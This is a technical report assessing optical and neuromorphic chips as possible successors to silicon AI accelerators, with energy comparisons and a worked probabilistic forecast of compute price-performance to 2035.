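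The bolder forecasts of the 1980s were about digital computers in which one light beam would switch another. David Miller, later a Stanford professor, helped start this work by finding semiconductors that could stay in either of two optical states. Optical switches could be very fast, and enthusiasts often spoke of computers a thousand times faster than electronic ones. In January 1990 Alan Huang's group at Bell Laboratories showed a digital optical processor made of lasers, lenses and arrays of small switches. It reportedly ran at about a million steps a second, while Intel's latest PC processors ran at 25 million or more. Stanford University's *Optical logic?* reports that others at Bell Laboratories later demonstrated systems with over 60,000 light beams, but no commercial computer followed.

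A forecaster could have seen the difficulty in 1990. Miller (1990), in *Device requirements for digital optical processing*, wrote that few optical effects were strong enough for logic and that most proposed devices failed basic requirements. He also thought optics had many potential advantages, especially for communication within processors. His assessment was a better forecast than the prediction of a thousandfold speedup. Even that speedup would have had to compete with silicon, since at Nordhaus's rates the cost of ordinary computing fell a thousandfold between 1990 and about 2000.

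The hope that optics would make logic faster also rested on a misunderstanding, according to Stanford's account of Miller's work. Transistors could already switch in trillionths of a second, and heat was probably the main reason chips ran slower than that. An optical switch that used more energy than a transistor would have had to run even slower.

### Miller's test for an optical transistor

Miller (2010), in *Are optical transistors the logical next step?*, set out six requirements that overlap with Keyes's list for computer devices.

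| Requirement | What it means for light |
|---|---|
| Cascadability | The output has the wavelength and beam shape that the next device needs |
| Fan-out | One output can drive at least two further devices |
| Restoration | Each device cleans up a degraded signal |
| Isolation | Light reflected into the output does not act as an input |
| No critical biasing | The device works without extremely precise settings |
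| Independence from loss | A 1 remains a 1 after some of the light has gone |

The last requirement rules out many simple designs. If any beam above half power counts as a 1, a path that loses 60 percent of the light turns a 1 into a 0. The Bell Laboratories device avoided this by comparing two beams, because the brighter beam stays brighter when both lose the same share of their light. According to Miller, it was apparently the only device that had met the requirements well enough for large systems.

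He also set an energy target for optical transistors of about 300 photons' worth of energy per operation, including all losses. That would match the tens of attojoules he expected future electronic transistors to need, a forecast that proved about right. On this evidence, a general-purpose optical computer looks very unlikely within fifteen years.

Miller's test is less informative about optical AI chips, because their electronics restore the numbers after each matrix multiplication. These chips have to compete with electronic accelerators on energy, precision and cost.

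### The chips of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 *Nature* published papers on processors from Lightmatter and Lightelligence. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* describes a package of six chips that ran an image-recognition network, the language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games. The processor groups numbers into blocks that share a scale factor, which reduces the range that the analog circuits must handle. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports that on a ten-category image test the processor reached 97.8 percent of the accuracy of a 32-bit digital version, without retraining.

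Lightmatter's processor consumes 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power. The light therefore accounts for 24 femtojoules per operation, out of a total of about 1,200. An H100 at its rated power uses about 710 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation. Lightmatter's control chips are made with an older manufacturing process, so a newer one should narrow the gap.

Liu and colleagues at Lightelligence emphasise speed of response. Their company's PACE processor multiplies by a 64-by-64 matrix in about 3 nanoseconds. It found solutions about 100 times faster than a commercial GPU on a kind of optimisation problem that repeats the same multiplication many times. Hadia and colleagues give PACE's efficiency as 2.38 trillion operations per second per watt with the lasers and 4.21 without them, so the lasers use over 40 percent of the energy.

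Microsoft's paper followed in September. The machine sends its signal around a loop of optics and analog electronics about every 20 nanoseconds until the signal settles, and converts the result to digital form only at the end. It sorted small pictures of digits and clothes into ten categories, but a digital layer applied 12,544 weights before the optical machine applied its 256.

| Machine | Largest matrix | Precision | Trillion operations a second | Femtojoules per operation |
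|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter (2025) | 128 × 128, four copies | 16-bit block format | 65.5 | 1,200 |
| Lightelligence PACE (2025) | 64 × 64 | 7.6 bits | 8.2 | 420, or 240 without lasers |
| Microsoft (2025) | 16 × 16 | 9-bit weights | about 0.03 | 2, projected for a larger machine |
| *LightIN* (2026) | 4 × 4 | 6.2 bits | 1.9 | 940 |
| Zhou and colleagues (2026) | 256 × 256 | 6 to 7 bits | 1,000 to 6,000 | 3 |
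| NVIDIA H100 (2022) | not applicable | 16 bits | 990 | 710 |
| NVIDIA B300 (2025) | not applicable | 4 bits | 15,000 | 93 |

These figures don't cover the same equipment or work. NVIDIA's are peak speeds at rated power, and the optical figures may leave out the host computer and main memory. How researchers count operations can matter even more. Hadia and colleagues list an optical chip, ACCEL, as some 50,000 times as efficient as an H100, but it was sorting pictures into three categories, and its makers credited over 99 percent of the operations to the optics.

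Microsoft's figure of 2 femtojoules assumes 25 modules with 100 million weights, running about 16 million times as fast as the existing machine. *On-chip 1 TOPS Hyperdimensional Photonic Tensor Core* (2026) similarly projects 491.5 trillion operations a second from tests of a 4-by-2 circuit. These estimates show what a design might do if its parts still worked together at scale, which was the main difficulty with ENIAC's tubes and IBM's superconducting junctions.

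The strongest recent result comes from Zhou, Xue and colleagues (2026), who describe in *Homodyne Photonic Tensor Processor exceeds 1,000-TOPS* a version of the design that multiplies two light signals on a detector. It generated accurate text with a language model of 0.5 billion weights. They measured 7-bit precision with 64 multipliers at a time and 6-bit precision across 25,600. If each of the 356 rows and columns carried its own 6-bit stream, the chip would need 43 trillion bits a second even at its slowest speed. An H100's main memory can't supply that much, so the chip would have to reuse numbers stored nearby.

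Taken at face value, the design's 3 femtojoules per operation makes it 31 times as efficient as the B300. If the design did not improve and digital chips became 30 to 40 percent more efficient each year, it would still be four to six times as efficient in 2031. That might attract buyers, but only if the advantage remained after memory and the remaining electronics were included. Simulations by Zhu and colleagues offer some evidence that it could, since one optical design built for attention used less energy than NVIDIA's B200 with converters, lasers and memory included. Converters and modulators still used the largest share of that energy.

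### Sending data by light

Using light to carry data between electronic chips is much easier than computing with it. A wire has to be charged to the signal voltage along its whole length, whereas an optical link only has to deliver enough light to charge a detector at the far end, so the energy it uses barely depends on distance. The data are digital, so the receiver can restore each bit, and AI developers don't have to change their models. Communications of the ACM notes that optical links also need far fewer optical devices than a general-purpose optical computer would.

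Miller argued in 2010 that optics could compete with copper wires much more easily than with transistors, and noted that optical links were already used between cabinets. They have since become standard between racks in AI data centres, while most connections within a rack are still copper. The next step is to put the optics in the same package as the processor. A typical plug-in optical module uses about 19 picojoules per bit. Lightmatter's figure for its packaged links is 2 picojoules, according to an abstract published by the industry association SEMI.

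*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Lightmatter's Passage M1000 can carry 114 trillion bits a second. That traffic would take about 2,200 watts at 19 picojoules per bit, more than a B300 draws, and about 230 watts at 2 picojoules per bit. Even at 2 picojoules per bit, moving an 8-bit number between chips uses over 20 times as much energy as multiplying and adding it on an H100, so there is still much to gain from better links.

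Lightmatter has put using light to connect chips ahead of using it to compute. It introduced the optical processor it described in *Nature* as a look at the future and said that today's problem was connecting millions of chips. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* says the company showed four racks of production hardware for such links in 2025. Lightmatter had just built one of the most advanced optical processors, so it had good information about both markets, although its choice may partly reflect where customers were spending money.

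Optical links are therefore the more likely way for optics to enter AI hardware over the next ten to fifteen years. A forecaster should count them as an improvement to the silicon paradigm, because transistors still do the arithmetic. Optical links will hardly change a chip's FLOP/s per dollar, but they should let developers use more chips efficiently on one job.

Forecasts for optical arithmetic remain bolder. In Live Science's *Scientists say they've eliminated a major AI bottleneck*, a researcher, Zhang, estimates that major AI platforms could adopt one new optical method within three to five years. That seems too soon, because the chips have yet to prove an advantage as complete systems. Optical links could help optical computing later, as games helped the GPU. If data centres buy millions of processors with lasers and modulators in the package, manufacturers will learn to make those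 parts cheaply, and designers who want to add optical multiplication will no longer have to pay to develop the whole technology.

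## Assessing neuromorphic computing

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single B300 accelerator draws 1,400. Engineers who build neuromorphic hardware hope to narrow this gap by copying two features of the brain. Its connections both store and process information, and most of its neurons are silent at any given moment.

### How a spiking neuron saves work

A neuron in an ordinary AI model outputs a number every time the model runs. A spiking neuron sends only identical brief pulses, called spikes. It keeps a running total, and each time one of its inputs fires, it adds that input's weight. When the total passes a threshold, the neuron fires and the total returns to zero. Suppose the threshold is 1. If two inputs with weights of 0.4 and 0.3 fire, the total rises to 0.7 and the neuron does not fire. If a third input with a weight of 0.5 then fires, the total reaches 1.2 and the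 neuron sends a spike.

An event-driven chip does the arithmetic for a connection only when a spike arrives. Because every spike is the same size, the chip can add the connection's weight without multiplying. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs and 5 percent of them fire, the chip does 50 additions, while a conventional chip does 1,000 multiply-adds.

However, one round of spikes carries little information. To express a number more finely, many designs run the network for several time steps and count how often each neuron fires. With 20 steps, the chip does 20 × 50, or 1,000 additions, so the count is equal again. The saving then depends on how cheap an addition is:

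relative energy = share of inputs firing × time steps × (energy of an addition ÷ energy of a multiply-add)

Researchers commonly assume that an addition takes 0.9 picojoules and a multiply-add takes 4.6, for 32-bit numbers in an old manufacturing process. Replacing a multiply-add with an addition then cuts energy about fivefold. With the short whole numbers that AI chips now use, the same process needs roughly 0.1 and 0.3 picojoules, so the saving is only threefold. The chip must also spend energy delivering each spike and looking up its weight, which can cancel the remaining saving.

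Another approach represents a number by the time at which a neuron fires. *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (Zhao, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) sets a reference time in the middle of each time window. A spike 2 milliseconds before the reference means +2, and one 3 milliseconds after it means −3. Each input then requires at most one addition, however finely the chip measures time, but each layer has to wait for the previous layer's window to end. The largest model had 1.5 billion weights. The models came close to ordinary ones on tests of language understanding and common sense, but were clearly worse at predicting the next word. The paper's energy figures are estimates from spike counts.

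### Analog neurons, digital neurons and NorthPole

Some neuromorphic chips, such as Heidelberg University's BrainScaleS-2, build each neuron from analog circuits. Others, such as Intel's Loihi 2, are digital. Loihi 2 has 120 small cores, each with its own memory. Each spike can carry a whole number, so the chip can also run ordinary neural networks and skip the values that are zero.

IBM built a digital spiking chip, TrueNorth, in 2014, but its later chip NorthPole does not use spikes. NorthPole does conventional arithmetic on 8-bit, 4-bit or 2-bit numbers, but spreads 192 megabytes of memory among its 256 cores so that weights stay on the chip while a model runs. Loihi 2 and NorthPole both represent numbers by switching silicon transistors, so they belong to the same computing paradigm as the GPU, and only the analog designs could bring about a paradigm shift.

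The table converts efficiency figures collected by Katti and colleagues into energy per operation, and uses the H100's plain 8-bit speed.

| Chip | Type | Process, nm | Femtojoules per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 | Digital, event-driven | 7 | 67 |
| SpiNNaker2 | Digital, event-driven | 22 | 160 |
| TrueNorth | Digital, spiking | 28 | 2,500 |
| BrainScaleS-2 | Analog neurons | 65 | 108,000 |
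| NVIDIA H100 | Digital, conventional | 5 | 350 |

Loihi 2 looks five times as efficient as the H100, but operations are counted differently for the two chips. Intel says its Hala Point system of 1,152 Loihi 2 chips processes 380 trillion 8-bit connections a second on at most 2,600 watts. That is up to 6.8 picojoules per connection, about 100 times the figure in the table. The table's figure probably includes operations that the chip skips. If nine in ten connections are missing and nine in ten neurons are silent, the chip performs only one in a hundred of the operations counted.

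An H100 at peak speed uses about 0.7 picojoules for a multiply-add. Loihi 2 uses 6.8 picojoules for each connection it processes, so it has to skip about nine in ten connections to match the H100's energy use. Its advantage depends on how sparse the network is and how busy the GPU would have been.

### Mead's forecast of 1990

Carver Mead of Caltech, who had worked on the 1972 estimate of how far transistors could shrink, named neuromorphic systems. In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems*, he estimated that a 1990 microprocessor used about 10^-7 joules per operation. He expected transistors to become ten times smaller within a decade and then approach fundamental limits, with digital chips using about 10^-9 joules per operation.

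He assumed that the brain has 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and that each receives ten pulses a second. That makes 10^16 operations a second on a few watts, or about 10^-16 joules per operation. At the digital limit, a machine would need 10 megawatts to match that rate.

Mead argued that digital chips wasted energy because they used about 100 times as much to charge wires as to charge transistors, and because they switched about 10,000 transistors for each operation. Any chip could recover much of the first loss by keeping data local. To recover the second, engineers would have to use a transistor's own physics to do the arithmetic, as his group did in a "silicon retina" that brings out the edges in an image. The retina used about 10^-11 joules per operation, 10,000 times less than a digital design made with the same process.

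| Mead in 1990 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Digital chips will stop improving near 10^-9 joules per operation | About 8 × 10^-10 per instruction in 2011; 9 × 10^-14 per 4-bit operation in 2025 |
| A digital machine will need 10 megawatts to match the brain's operations | About 1 kilowatt, using 4-bit operations |
| Analog circuits will use advanced manufacturing more fully than any rival | Digital chips took nearly all of the market |
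| Analog systems will fill whole wafers in 10 to 20 years | Research machines only |

*Our Technology*, from a neuromorphic laboratory at Stanford, judges Mead's forecast correct because one computer instruction still took ten million times as much energy as one signal at a synapse. That ratio was about right for ordinary processors in 2011. Intel's Core i7-2600K, rated at 95 watts, used about 0.8 billionths of a joule per instruction. But AI accelerators do hundreds of multiplications per instruction on short numbers, and the B300's 4-bit operations use about 10,000 times less energy than Mead's limit. Like the limits claimed for lithography, his figure assumed that designs would stay the same.

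By Mead's count, the brain's lead in energy efficiency over the best digital chips has shrunk from a factor of ten million to about 900. The lead disappears under other plausible assumptions. If the brain has 10^14 synapses that each receive one pulse a second, its 20 watts come to 200 femtojoules per event, more than twice what the B300 uses for a 4-bit operation. A synapse may do more than a 4-bit operation, so neither ratio shows how much more efficient a brain-like chip would be.

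Mead's forecast for analog circuits did badly. A Heidelberg University group built research machines with analog neurons on uncut wafers, but no mass market followed. Mead had argued that defects and heat made whole-wafer digital chips impractical, but Cerebras has sold them since 2019, using spare cores to work around defects and liquid cooling to remove heat.

### Language models on neuromorphic hardware

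Recent results cover models far smaller than those that data centres mostly serve.

| System | Weights | Accuracy | Energy result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, 2025 | 370 million | 39.8%, against 51.1% for a 500-million-weight Qwen2 | About half per token, estimated | Small NVIDIA Jetson GPU |
| Loihi 2 with sparser activity, 2026 | 370 million | Close to the dense version | Up to 16 times less, projected | Small GPU for edge devices |
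| Winner-take-all spiking model, 2026 | 1 billion | 43.6%, against 44.3% | 17% as much, probably calculated | Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights |
| Programmable chip running a spiking model | 1.5 billion | Not given | 19.8 times as efficient | GPU |
| NorthPole rack, 2025 | 8 billion | 56.8%, against 56.4% | About 1 joule per token | None |

The first result comes from Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*. Their model keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention, and its weights take only three values, one of which is zero. They estimated that it uses 405 millijoules on Loihi 2 for each token (a word or part of one) it writes. Two ordinary models on the Jetson needed at least 719 and 785, but those ran in 16-bit arithmetic. On the six tests, where random guessing would score about 33 percent,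 the model on Loihi 2 scored only about 7 points above chance, compared with 18 for Qwen2.

Abreu and colleagues also ran their model on an H100, which used about 10,000 millijoules per token when generating text for a single user. An H100 normally serves many users at once, so most of it was idle. Processing a 16,000-token prompt keeps a GPU much busier, and on that task the H100 used 0.9 millijoules per token while Loihi 2 used 3.7.

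In *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026) made a model of the same type sparser. During training, the model learns a threshold for each layer, and values closer to zero than the threshold become zero. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a value of 0.3 becomes 0 and a value of 2 becomes 1.5. This removed up to 76 percent of the multiply-adds with little loss of quality.

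GPUs struggle to skip such zeros because their memory delivers data in large continuous blocks and their cores work in lockstep. Event-driven chips can skip each zero separately. Richter and colleagues projected a gain on Loihi 2 of up to 5.4 times over the dense version. Skipping 76 percent of the arithmetic would account for only 1 ÷ 0.24, or 4.2 times, so the rest presumably comes from sending fewer messages between chips. Nobody has yet measured the sparse model on the hardware.

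The third result, from *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026), is weaker than it looks. The accuracy figures appear to be averages over three multiple-choice tests on which guessing would score about 42 percent, so both the spiking model and its rival barely beat chance. On much the same tests, the Qwen2 model that Abreu and colleagues used averaged 59 percent with a third as many weights as the rival. *SpikeMLLM* (2026) reports that the programmable chip was 2.2 times as fast as the paper's GPU baseline.

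NorthPole is the most convincing as a complete system. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a rack of 288 cards that draws 30 kilowatts and runs three copies of an IBM language model without losing accuracy. Each user gets a new token every 2.8 milliseconds. But each copy takes up 84 cards, which together generate about 10,000 tokens a second, using only about 1 percent of their peak arithmetic speed. The chips' memory can hold the text of only 28 users per copy, too few to keep the cards busy. The design suits customers who need fast replies from small models.

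### The argument from the brain

*Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years on a new chip architecture, possibly a neuromorphic one. Tan's benchmark is the brain's 20 watts, thousands of times less than a rack of AI chips draws. The brain proves that a physical system can be intelligent on 20 watts, but not that spikes are the reason, since it also has slow signals, dense three-dimensional wiring and memory in every connection.

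Katti and colleagues cite estimates that the cortex uses about 1.7 watts for communication and 0.05 watts for computation. They conclude that designers should cut communication first, and that sparse spikes should help. NorthPole is evidence that designers can get part of this benefit without spikes by keeping memory beside the arithmetic.

Spiking networks are harder to train than ordinary ones. Standard training makes many small adjustments based on how each one changes the output, but a spiking neuron either fires or doesn't, so its response isn't gradual. Researchers replace this abrupt jump with a smooth curve during training, or convert a trained ordinary network into a spiking one. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* notes that conversion preserves accuracy but typically needs many time steps, which slow the network and use up the savings from sparse activity.

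Katti and colleagues, who favour neuromorphic hardware, also point to immature software and a lack of commercial tasks suited to spike-based computing. They think data centres are unlikely to install racks of neuromorphic chips next to GPUs soon, because the field lacks the necessary hardware, software and ways to serve many users at once.

The reported gains may also shrink against a better baseline. *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025) found that Loihi 2 used at most a third as much energy as a Jetson to remove noise from live audio. But the Jetson ran in 32-bit arithmetic while Loihi 2 used 8-bit weights, and the paper acknowledges that a better-optimised Jetson version might narrow the gap.

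Even the projected 16-fold gain may not last. The Jetson used in the 2025 comparison went on sale in 2023. If small GPUs improve by 30 to 40 percent a year, as data-centre accelerators have, a 16-fold lead over a 2023 chip would shrink to a lead of between 1.1-fold and 2-fold over a 2031 chip. Event-driven chips would improve too, since they use the same transistors, but their makers would have to keep paying for new versions.

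### Low-power sensing

Neuromorphic chips already have an advantage in devices that must watch or listen all the time on a small battery. Event cameras suit these chips because each pixel sends data only when its brightness changes. An ordinary camera with 128 × 128 pixels sends about 490,000 values a second at 30 frames a second. If 1 percent of the pixels change from one frame to the next, an event camera sends about 4,900.

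*Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) reports that Speck, a chip that combines such a sensor with a spiking processor, uses 0.42 milliwatts when nothing happens and 0.7 to 15 milliwatts in typical vision tasks. At 15 milliwatts, it could run for six weeks on a 15-watt-hour battery, about the size of a phone's. A Jetson at its full 15 watts would drain the same battery in an hour, although it can do far more work in that time. Katti and colleagues also describe an insect-sized drone that steers by vision with Intel's first Loihi chip.

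Sensors could provide an existing market for neuromorphic chips, as games did for GPUs. But a sensor chip needs little memory and is idle most of the time, while a data-centre chip must hold billions of weights and stay busy to recover its cost. Success in sensing would therefore be weaker evidence of a coming shift in AI hardware than one event-driven system that served a large language model to many users with less energy than a current accelerator.

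## Putting a possible shift into a forecast: a worked example

Analog, optical and neuromorphic chips have yet to beat a current accelerator as whole systems, but a forecaster looking nine or more years ahead can't rule out that one of them will. This six-step example estimates how much more AI computing a dollar will buy in 2035 than in 2026, first with silicon alone and then with a possible shift.

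1. Choose a measure. The example uses FLOP/s per dollar in a fixed number format.
2. Choose a growth rate. It uses 37 percent a year, with 25 and 49 percent as alternatives.
3. Find out how far off such extrapolations have usually been, and turn that into a range.
4. Decide how much cheaper a challenger might be and how much of the work it might take.
5. Give that outcome a probability and combine it with the trend.
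6. Watch for signs that should change the probability.

### How far off extrapolations usually are

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a steady amount, the drift, plus a random shock whose typical size is K. The next year's change starts from the new cost, so the effect of a shock persists.

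To forecast τ years ahead, they extend the average change over the past m years. The expected squared error, on a logarithmic scale, is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from accumulated shocks. The term τ²/m comes from misjudging the drift, and it grows faster because a wrong rate adds error in the same direction every year. With 18 years of data, the two terms are equal at a horizon of 18 years.

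Farmer and Lafond collected costs for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that were clearly improving, from transistors and solar panels to Japanese beer. They then pretended to stand in each past year, looked only at the previous six years of costs, and forecast up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts to check. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large, because a good year tends to follow a good year. They allowed for this with a carry-over number, θ, which changes the expected squared error to

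K² × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m) − 2θ] ÷ (1 + θ²)

A θ of 0.63 matched the errors at nearly every horizon. That value was chosen to fit the errors, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, but the same value worked for 53 very different technologies. Forecasts also improved with more years of data, up to the 16 that could be tested, which is a good reason to prefer a long record of chip prices to the last three years.

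The direction of the forecast errors varied between studies. Farmer and Lafond found that costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast at long horizons. But *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a comparison of six energy technologies in which costs fell faster than both experts and trend models predicted. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) found that its random-walk forecasts erred in the same direction, though the error was small enough to be chance.

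The method would have failed badly in 1939. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies have larger shocks, with K roughly 0.02 + 0.76 × the yearly rate of improvement. The cost of computing had been falling by only 1.1 percent a year, which gives a K of about 0.03 and a typical error of about 20 percent over 16 years. But the extrapolated cost for 1955 would have been about 80 times too high. Errors made during one paradigm don't help much in estimating the error when it ends, so the example adds the shift separately.

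### How well people have forecast technology

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts judge the list. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that the experts rated about 45 percent of the forecasts accurate, although Kahn and Wiener had said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of them. Widespread business use of computers scored well and human hibernation badly. About 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with under half in every other field. Albright suggested that steady trends in the capability and cost of these technologies were already visible in 1967.

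Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found higher accuracy. Army scientists scored 81 forecasts for 2020, drawn from five works of the 1990s, including one novel, for accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.76, with 0.87 for information technologies and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection.

Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as true if anyone in the world had a tested prototype, a product on sale or an experimental system in use by 2020. By that standard, a forecast that optical AI processors would exist by 2025 counts as correct, although they do almost none of the world's AI computing. Kott and Perconti also cite a 2013 study by Fye and others that used a stricter test, in which the event had to happen close to the forecast date. About 38 percent of forecasts for six to ten years ahead passed, and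 only 14 percent of longer ones. A forecast that a new paradigm will take over by a given year should be judged by the stricter test.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions with what happened and found that predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change. Experts in the relevant field did no better than other people. Predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. That gap may partly explain why Luu, who graded well-known futurists, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 percent, even though Kurzweil's curve for price-performance since 1939 has held up. This example therefore forecasts how much computing a dollar will buy and leaves out how people will use it.

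### The trend to 2035

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) gives the longest consistent record for data-centre chips. From the mid-2000s to 2025, performance per dollar grew 31 percent a year in 32-bit arithmetic and 41 percent in 16-bit. The middle rate in the table lies between those two.

| Growth a year | Basis | Gain from 2026 to 2035 |
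|---|---|---|
| 25% | Whole AI supercomputers, 2019–25 | 7 times |
| 37% | Close to NVIDIA's long-run record | 17 times |
| 49% | Accelerators sold in 2023–25, in bit-operations | 36 times |

All three rates are for arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth per dollar (bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can fetch data) grew only about 8 percent a year, which doubles it in nine years. If a job now spends half its time on arithmetic and half waiting for memory, its cost in 2035 would be 0.5 ÷ 17 + 0.5 ÷ 2, or 0.28 of today's. That is a gain of 3.6 times, compared with 17 times for arithmetic alone.

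The growth rate of price-performance may also depend on how many chips people buy. Under an experience curve, cost falls by a constant fraction each time cumulative production doubles. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested these curves on 51 products and found that they forecast about as well as simple time trends, because production usually grows at a steady rate. AI chips could be an exception. If price-performance grows 37 percent a year while the cumulative computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year, cost falls 21 percent with each doubling of that total. If limited electricity held the total's growth to 1.6-fold a year, the same relationship would imply that price-performance grows about 18 percent a year, for only a fourfold gain by 2035. This assumes that making more chips lowers their cost, but lower costs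 probably also lead to more production.

For the range around 17, Farmer and Lafond's relationship gives a K of 0.26 at this growth rate. Epoch AI found that a dollar bought 23 percent more performance in 2024 than in 2023, and 91 percent more in 2025 than in 2024. These changes imply a K of about 0.31, so 0.26 looks reasonable. With 18 years of data and a nine-year horizon, τ + τ²/m is 13.5, and the carry-over raises this to 24.1. The typical error is 0.26 × √24.1, or 1.28 on a logarithmic scale. An 80 percent range extends 1.28 typical errors on each side of the central forecast, which means dividing and multiplying that forecast by about 5.

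| Forecast for | Central gain | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 2.6 times | 1.2 to 5.7 times |
| 2035 | 17 times | 3.3 to 87 times |
| 2041 | 112 times | 11 to 1,200 times |

The range for 2035 is much wider than 7 to 36 times, which covers slightly less than half of the probability. Presenting 25 and 49 percent as the low and high cases therefore leaves out slightly more than half of the probability.

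The top of the range is probably too high, though. The statistics don't reflect how few bits remain to be removed from number formats. A gain of 87 times would require growth of 64 percent a year, while the generous estimate of what could drive improvement in silicon chips came to about 50 percent a year, or 38 times by 2035. A forecaster who trusts that estimate could reasonably lower the top of the range towards 40 times for silicon alone.

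### What a partial shift would change

Suppose a challenger does each operation at a tenth of the incumbent's cost in 2035. The average cost of computing depends on the share of the work it takes over:

cost = (1 − share) + share ÷ 10

| Challenger's share of the work | Average cost | Extra gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.82 | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 0.55 | 1.8 times |
| 80% | 0.28 | 3.6 times |
| 100% | 0.10 | 10 times |

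A tenfold cost advantage saves little until the challenger does most of the work, because the remaining work still costs as much as before. The shares here are of computation, not spending. A challenger that did 20 percent of the work at a tenth of the cost would receive only 0.02 ÷ 0.82, or 2.4 percent, of the money, so sales figures would understate its progress.

Epoch AI's sales data show the same effect within silicon. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 offered 5.9 and 4.4 times as many bit-operations per dollar as an H100, while NVIDIA's best-selling chip offered 2.3 times as many. The two custom chips took about 5 percent of spending and supplied about 11 percent of the performance, which raised the average performance per dollar by only 7 percent. (Part of their advantage comes from the different prices that Epoch AI uses for them.)

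### Giving the shift a probability

Farmer and Lafond give a formula for the chance that one technology will become cheaper than another. In their example, solar panels start at three times the cost of a rival whose cost stays flat on average. If the panels get about 10 percent cheaper each year, they have an even chance of being cheaper than the rival after about 11 years. The formula needs several years of prices for both technologies, and nobody yet sells analog or optical chips to data centres in large enough volumes to provide those prices.

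The historical frequency of shifts gives a rough starting point. Since 1945 there have been three, to tubes, to transistors and to integrated circuits. At three shifts in 81 years, the chance of at least one in nine years is

1 − e^(−9 × 3 ÷ 81) = 28 percent

However, there has been no shift since about 1975. Those 51 years contain 5.7 nine-year periods. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, gives a chance of 1 ÷ (5.7 + 2), or 13 percent, of a shift in the next nine years.

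Even 13 percent may be too high for this example, which requires the challenger to do 80 percent of the work by 2035. Transistors took about 13 years from their announcement to replace tubes in new machines, and no AI challenger is clearly as far along now as the transistor was in 1948. The table uses several illustrative probabilities. Readers can reproduce it by drawing many random outcomes from the trend and multiplying the chosen percentage of them by 3.6.

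| Chance of a shift by 2035 | Central gain | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17 times | 3.3 to 87 times |
| 5% | 18 times | 3.4 to 97 times |
| 10% | 19 times | 3.5 to 107 times |
| 30% | 24 times | 4.2 to 153 times |

A 10 percent chance of a shift raises the central forecast from 17 to 19, about the same as raising annual growth from 37 to 39 percent. Using 25 percent growth instead of 37 would cut the forecast by more than half. For 2035, a forecaster should therefore spend more effort on the silicon trend than on the odds of a shift. The possibility of a shift matters more to someone who cares about the average outcome, which it raises by 26 percent, or about unlikely but very large gains. It also matters more over longer periods, since the same two methods put the chance of a shift within fifteen years at 19 and 43 percent.

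### Signs that a shift is getting closer

Past cases suggest four things to watch.

| Sign | Historical case | What to look for now |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-system results | IBM's superconducting switches took 13 picoseconds, but the main signal path of its planned computer needed 3.7 nanoseconds | A large language model running on the new hardware, with memory, converters and cooling in the energy figure |
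| Volume manufacture | The Cray-3's maker had to spread the cost of its own factory over about a dozen machines | Orders for thousands of units from an existing factory |
| Buyers outside research | Gamers paid for years of GPU development | Repeat orders from companies that aren't testing the technology |
| Software support | NVIDIA introduced CUDA in 2006 | Ordinary AI programs that run without rewriting |

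Some of these signs come years in advance. *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (2024) credits CUDA with opening GPUs to developers outside graphics. CUDA came out six years before the image-recognition contest of 2012, so a forecaster who was watching software had plenty of warning.

A sign should change the probability according to how much more often it appears before a shift than at other times. Suppose the starting chance is 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, and whole-system results are three times as common before a shift as at other times. The odds become 3 to 9, which is 25 percent. A second, equally strong sign would raise the chance to 50 percent if the two were independent. They usually aren't, because a chip that performs well as a system attracts buyers and programmers.

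Signs can also mislead. The REAC analog computers had passed most of these tests by 1950, but analog machines lost to digital computers, which improved faster.

### Why the record may not carry over

Three shifts are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If shifts happen at random at a constant average rate, three in 81 years is compatible with a 7 to 62 percent chance of at least one shift in nine years. The rate may not be constant either, since all three happened in the first 30 years.

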